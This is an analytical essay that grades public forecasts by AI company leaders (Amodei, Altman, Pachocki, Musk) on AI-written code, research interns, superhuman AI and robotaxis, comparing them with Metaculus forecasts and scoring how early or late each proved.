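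Claims by Anthropic staff grew stronger over the winter. At Davos in January 2026, Amodei said that some of his engineers no longer wrote any code themselves. The same month, Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, said Claude had written all of his code for more than two months. But an Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune that the share for the whole company was 70–90%. The people who build a coding tool are likely to be among its heaviest users, so Cherny's experience is weak evidence of the company average.

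Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* later gave a more precise figure. As of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company was merging, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Amodei was right to expect a huge and rapid change. But fourteen months after he spoke, the company still claimed only "more than 80%" by this measure, and it would presumably have announced 90% if it could.

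The verdict depends on whose code counts and how it is counted.

| Code that counts | AI's share around October 2025 | Verdict on "three to six months" |
|---|---|---|
| All professional software | No good figure, but lower than at Anthropic | Missed by a wide margin |
| All lines merged at Anthropic | About 50%, by Redwood's estimate | Missed |
| Lines merged by the keenest teams at Anthropic | About 90% | Roughly met |
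| All useful code at Anthropic, including throwaway scripts | Closer to 90% than 50% | Uncertain |

A listener in March 2025 would most naturally have chosen the first row, because Amodei spoke of "the world" and was answering a question about employment. His defence in October relied on the third row, and the choice of row matters more than any dispute about the facts.

Redwood Research also tried to score the missed prediction, taking "three to six months" to mean a median of four and a half months and a 65% chance of success within six. On the company-wide reading, that gives a Brier score of 0.42 (lower is better). Redwood's writer had expected the prediction to fail and claims a little over one "bit" of credit, or odds of slightly more than 2 to 1 in the writer's favour. That credit depends on the writer having given the prediction less than a 30% chance, a probability the writer admits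 to guessing afterwards.

A large share of code written by AI doesn't imply an equally large gain in output. If AI wrote 90% of the code and programmers wrote the rest at their old speed, one might expect them to work ten times as fast, but Redwood Research guessed that the gain would be less than double because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of code of little value. *My picture of the present in AI* estimated that AI made research engineers at the leading companies about 1.4 times as fast at the start of 2026, rising to 1.6 times at OpenAI and Anthropic a few months later. A legislator worried about jobs would have learned more by asking Amodei to estimate this speedup.

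### OpenAI's research intern

Altman's dates of September 2026 and March 2028 are better known than Pachocki's description of the systems they refer to, which he gave a few minutes earlier in the same livestream. By September 2026, he spoke of having "quite capable AI research interns that can meaningfully accelerate our researchers", using a significant amount of computing power. By March 2028, he wanted a system "capable of autonomously delivering on larger research projects". An unofficial transcript, *Sam, Jakub, and Wojciech on the future of OpenAI with audience Q&A* (2025), records both remarks.

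Both men hedged so heavily that their statements hardly count as promises, but none of the statements gives a probability. Pachocki said that OpenAI might be "quite wrong" about the dates. Besides using the words "plausible" and "totally fail", Altman recalled that the company had set goals and "missed them miserably before". Later in the livestream, he said OpenAI had "a realistic shot" at a very important step forward by the following September.

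Pachocki introduced the dates as "internal goals" and said OpenAI used them to plan its work. They are best classed as targets that include a vague forecast. OpenAI declared on 6 September 2026 that it had met the first target "according to our measurements", but the description of an intern had changed by then.

| When | Who gave the description | What the intern had to do |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Pachocki, on the livestream | Meaningfully speed up OpenAI's researchers |
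| After the livestream | Pachocki, as paraphrased by MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East | Handle whole packages of work and reliably propose follow-on experiments |
| March 2026 | Pachocki, in an interview | Take on tasks that would take a person a few days |
| September 2026 | OpenAI | Carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days |

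The last version is easier to meet than the second, because a system can carry out tasks without proposing any experiments. But MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East only paraphrases the requirement to propose experiments, so it's weak evidence of a lowered standard. The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist trusts AI with experiments* reports that Pachocki had used the "few days" test six months earlier, so OpenAI didn't invent it at the last moment. The September wording is also a fair description of an intern's job, since human interns mostly work on well-defined tasks under somebody's direction.

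A bigger problem is that the original test concerned the system's effect on research, and nobody set a threshold for "meaningfully". OpenAI offered mostly impressions of that effect, writing that its findings were "consistent with the broader impression many of us have internally" that the tools were speeding up research. Its published figures measured activity. Besides the spending and agent hours described earlier, it reported that the heaviest tenth of users each consumed more than $7,000 worth of AI a day. Researchers were running more experiments each than at any time since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, but it noted that they also had much more computing power.

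The most relevant evidence was agents' success rate on tasks that researchers had given them. OpenAI graded these tasks with an AI classifier, leaving out those with uncertain outcomes, and found that success rates generally rose from January to July 2026. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning made up a tiny share of what the agents wrote.

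The definition includes "under human direction", so needing help doesn't contradict it. But it refers to tasks of a few days, and four to eight hours is at most one working day. OpenAI says agents need more steering as tasks get more complex, so the longer tasks probably needed even more help.

Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and published the grade itself. It accepted that the numbers were probably accurate, but argued that better models arriving faster would be more convincing than a large AI bill. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* similarly argued that the ratio of 3.1 agent workdays to each human workday measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

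OpenAI's side has one argument that comes closer to the ordinary meaning of "intern". In July 2026 Noam Brown, a senior researcher at the company, told The Information that he would choose its GPT-5.6 model over a human research intern for most tasks. This is an employee's personal preference, but he has presumably worked with both.

It seems fair to say that OpenAI met its target as it defined it in 2026, but outsiders can't tell whether it met the one Pachocki described in 2025. An outside laboratory could settle much of this by giving the system and real interns the same fifty projects and comparing the results.

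The March 2028 target is still open, and OpenAI's staff may delay it. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that Pachocki published a separate essay over the same weekend that called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. If the companies follow his advice, a missed date would be partly due to the slowdown he recommended.

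### Musk on superhuman AI and self-driving cars

In an April 2024 interview with Nicolai Tangen, who runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund, Elon Musk said that if AGI meant AI "smarter than the smartest human", it would "probably" arrive "next year, within two years". He had told The New York Times in July 2020 that AI would be vastly smarter than humans in less than five years.

Musk's 2024 answer contains two deadlines, the end of 2025 and April 2026, and it is unclear which one "probably" applies to. He also cited chip and electricity shortages as limits on progress. Both the 2020 and 2024 statements were forecasts. Musk had some influence on the result in 2024, since he had founded xAI the year before and was trying to catch up with other laboratories, but he was describing the whole field.

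The best evidence that Musk's 2024 prediction failed is his own testimony in the OpenAI trial in spring 2026, when he still put AI "smarter than any human" in the future, as soon as the following year. Most listeners wouldn't call an AI "smarter than the smartest human" if it beat people at some subjects and failed at others, and Musk evidently wouldn't either. So the forecast is hard to defend by arguing that AI already beat nearly everyone at mathematics or programming by the end of 2025.

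His three statements imply dates of about mid-2025, the end of 2025 and 2027 at the earliest. He made the first and last statements nearly six years apart, and the date slipped by roughly one and a half to two and a half years in that time. By the test for a receding date, the event is getting closer, but more slowly than he expected. The real slip may be larger, because the last statement gave an earliest date rather than a likely one.

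Musk's record on self-driving cars is longer and worse. In October 2016 he said Tesla's goal was to show a car driving itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017. In April 2019 he told investors that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road within "a year, maybe a year and three months, but next year for sure".

He presented the first date as a goal he felt good about, so it was a target. The second was a forecast with almost no hedging, and it was close to a commitment because he was using it to sell cars. He did say that regulators wouldn't approve the service everywhere, and he admitted at the same event that he was sometimes late.

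Tesla did not make the drive across the country in 2017, and it had no robotaxis by the end of 2020. It began carrying paying passengers in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, with an employee in each passenger seat. The service took 74 months to start, instead of the predicted 12 to 15, and began with perhaps a dozen cars instead of a million.

Sympathetic graders call this late but right. Musk's 2019 claim also has a literal defence. He meant that a software update would turn existing Teslas into robotaxis, and Tesla had built over a million cars by 2020. The update didn't arrive, and in January 2025 Musk conceded that Tesla would have to replace the computer in many of those cars if their owners had paid for self-driving.

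A forecast that members of the public would ride in driverless taxis somewhere in 2020 would have come true, because Alphabet's Waymo opened driverless rides to the public near Phoenix that October. Musk was wrong about Tesla's own product and its scale, which a chief executive might be expected to know best.

### Powerful AI by late 2026 or early 2027

Amodei prefers the term "powerful AI" for something close to AGI. He described it in October 2024 as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. It could do anything a person can do on a computer, work alone for days or weeks, and run as millions of copies. The table shows how his predicted date for it has changed since.

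| When | Where | What Amodei or Anthropic said | Dates implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | *Machines of Loving Grace* | Could come as early as 2026, but might take much longer | 2026 or later |
| March 2025 | Anthropic's advice to the White House | "We expect" it in late 2026 or early 2027 | October 2026 to March 2027 |
| March 2025 | Council on Foreign Relations | Two, three, "maybe four" years, with "70 or 80 percent confidence" | March 2027 to March 2029 |
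| January 2026 | *The Adolescence of Technology* | Perhaps only one or two years away, but possibly much further | 2027 or later |
| June 2026 | *Policy on the AI Exponential* | "Likely" if the scaling laws hold for "only a year or two longer" | Mid-2027 to mid-2028 |

The hedges in Anthropic's predictions changed more than the dates. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei (2024) gave 2026 as an early possibility. Five months later, Anthropic cited that essay in its advice to the White House, but now presented the timeline as what it expected. Redwood Research notes in a second article on Anthropic's predictions that some of the company's statements sound like a probability above 50%, and others only like a substantial chance. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) returned to the more cautious wording.

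All of these are forecasts, but the one from June is conditional. *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026) makes powerful AI depend on more computing power continuing to improve AI, as the scaling laws predict. This condition is technical and outside Anthropic's control, but people could argue for a long time about whether it had held.

The predicted date has moved later or earlier depending on which March 2025 statement a grader starts from. The window Anthropic gave the White House that month had its midpoint around New Year 2027. The midpoint of the June 2026 window is about December 2027, so by this measure the date slipped 11 months over a 15-month period. But the range Amodei gave the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025 had its midpoint in March 2028, so by that measure his date has moved three months earlier.

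In an early 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Amodei said that the technology had advanced about as he expected, "plus or minus a year or two here and there". That margin is reasonable for a forecast of this kind, but it is several times wider than the six-month window in Anthropic's advice, which policymakers may have taken literally.

The prediction is still open in October 2026 because its window has only just begun. To judge it, Redwood Research turned Amodei's description of powerful AI into three abilities: doing practically all AI research and development without people, practically all the remote work at a given company or laboratory in most scientific fields, and the great majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely. If AI obviously can't do any of these by the start of July 2027, Redwood will count the prediction as false.

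This rule is generous to Anthropic. It allows three extra months, and one success out of three would be enough to avoid a clear failure. It also leaves a wide range of outcomes in which the prediction is neither clearly true nor clearly false. For example, powerful AI was supposed to prove unsolved mathematical theorems, and AI has made great progress on that. But OpenAI reported in September 2026 that people still set its research priorities and judge which results to pursue, so its AI was still some way from having the first of the three abilities.

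Redwood also estimated that, for powerful AI to arrive in March 2027, AI should be making research engineers 1.8 times as fast by March 2026, almost three times as fast by June, and about five times as fast by September. *My picture of the present in AI*, which dates from before Anthropic announced its Mythos model, put the speed-up at 1.6 times, only slightly below the March 2026 figure. The June and September figures are much higher, and OpenAI gave no overall speed-up in September to compare with them.

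At the time of publication, the Redwood writer put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at about 6%, and assumed that Anthropic meant about 50%. On those numbers, a failed prediction would favour the writer's estimate by just under 2 to 1 (0.94 to 0.5), while a successful one would favour Anthropic's by more than 8 to 1 (0.5 to 0.06). A miss should therefore lower trust in Anthropic's dates only moderately, which is one more reason to be sure what probability the company had in mind.

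Individual employees' dates may differ from their company's. The Free Press Journal's *'All Humans Will Be Permanently Unemployable'* reports that Tao Lin, a researcher at Anthropic, expects "broadly superhuman" AI around the end of 2027. He called this his personal forecast, not the company's position. His definition resembles Amodei's, and his date is about nine months after the end of Anthropic's original window.

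### Predictions that came true or were too cautious

In the October 2025 livestream, Altman also called it "plausible" that the models of 2026 would begin to make "small discoveries", and "medium or maybe even larger" ones by 2028. He gave no probability and didn't define a small discovery. This was a forecast, but of something OpenAI was working hard to bring about. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East strengthened it slightly by writing that Altman "expects" the small discoveries.

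OpenAI has since announced that one of its models disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry, which studies arrangements of points and shapes. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, an overview by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, includes the announcement in its reading list. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published what it called a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations that describe how fluids move and carries a $1 million prize.

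The first half of Altman's forecast came true on time if the geometry result holds up. If mathematicians also accept the Navier–Stokes solution, the second half was too cautious by more than a year, because the solution would count as a large discovery, not a small or medium one. A grader should record the first half as a hit and leave the second open until mathematicians finish checking the solution.

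Mathematicians have complained more about OpenAI's conduct than about its models' ability. Scientific American quotes one, Fournier-Facio, saying that OpenAI is "now fully participating in high-level research" and should therefore meet the same academic standards as everyone else. Because he was criticising the company, his description of its research is better evidence than an employee's praise would be. A stricter grader could still object that Altman was talking about science in general, and that mathematics is unusually easy for AI because a proof can be checked without a laboratory.

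Amodei also made a successful prediction in the Council on Foreign Relations interview that produced the 90% figure. He said Anthropic's models were approaching level 3 on the company's AI safety level (ASL) scale and that "we may actually hit that this year". An ASL-3 model could help an unskilled person do dangerous work, for instance with biological weapons, that would normally require a doctorate in virology.

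He again said only "may", so the forecast could not be proved wrong, and Anthropic itself decides which level applies. In May 2025, about ten weeks later, the company introduced ASL-3 safeguards for its new model, Claude Opus 4, as a precaution, because it had not established whether the model had crossed the threshold. The forecast correctly predicted when Anthropic would need the safeguards, but nobody can say whether the model was as dangerous as predicted.

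In the same interview, Amodei recalled that his group had predicted in 2019 that models would earn billions of dollars and help people write code within five years. Both happened. But he described the prediction after the fact, without a dated document or a list of what else the group expected, so it doesn't belong in a record of his forecasts.

### The size of the errors, and the dates still open

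The settled cases differ a great deal in how much time the leader allowed and how much the event took.

| Prediction | Time allowed | What happened | Who could judge it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI writes 90% of code | 3–6 months | "More than 80%" at Anthropic after 14 months | Mostly Anthropic |
| Over a million Tesla robotaxis | 12–15 months | A small service after 74 months | Anyone |
| AI smarter than the smartest human (2024) | About 20–24 months | Not yet, by Musk's own later testimony | Anyone, given a definition |
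| Automated research intern | 11 months | Declared complete after 10 months | OpenAI |
| Small discoveries by AI | 14 months | A disproved conjecture within that time | Mathematicians |
| ASL-3 | Under 10 months | Safeguards after about 10 weeks | Anthropic |

All three missed predictions were too early. The development Amodei predicted took more than twice as long as the upper end of his range, and the robotaxis took about five times as long as predicted. No leader here gave a confident date that proved much too late, although Altman's forecast for larger discoveries may prove to be the first.

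Altman and Amodei hedged all three successful predictions with "plausible" or "may", and in two cases the company that made the prediction also decided whether it had come true. The leaders may be better at forecasting their own companies' next steps than outside events. Musk's robotaxi predictions count against that explanation, and six hand-picked cases can't settle it.

Public forecasts on the website Metaculus can be compared with lab leaders' predictions whose dates have not yet passed. The site's two main questions about AGI use different tests, and the harder test requires, among other things, a robot that can assemble a model car.

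| Source | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March 2025 | Powerful AI | Late 2026 or early 2027 |
| Musk, spring 2026 | AI smarter than any human | 2027 at the earliest |
| Amodei, June 2026 | Powerful AI, if scaling continues | Mid-2027 to mid-2028 |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Automated AI researcher (a target) | March 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "First general AI system" | October 2032 |

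The leaders' dates all come before both Metaculus dates, except that Hassabis's latest range starts in late 2028, slightly after the earlier Metaculus date and before the later one. About 1,800 people had answered the first Metaculus question and about 1,900 the second. These forecasters have no product to sell, but many of them follow the leaders' statements closely, so their forecasts aren't fully independent. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts, using a demanding definition, gave much later dates than either group.

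The events differ too much to compare directly, but "weakly general AI" is easier than powerful AI in most respects, and Metaculus still predicts it later than Amodei predicts powerful AI. The different definitions therefore can't explain the gap, and at least one of the two is probably wrong about the pace of progress.

A reader could adjust Amodei's open date for his past error. His 90% forecast allowed six months at most, but by the merged-code measure it took at least 14, or at least 2.3 times as long, assuming the share hadn't already reached 90% by May 2026. Multiplying "a year or two" from June 2026 by 2.3 gives a range from about October 2028 to early 2031, which lies between Metaculus's two dates. But this correction rests on a single forecast about a different subject. By OpenAI's own account, its research intern arrived on schedule, so the same method would leave its March 2028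 date unchanged.
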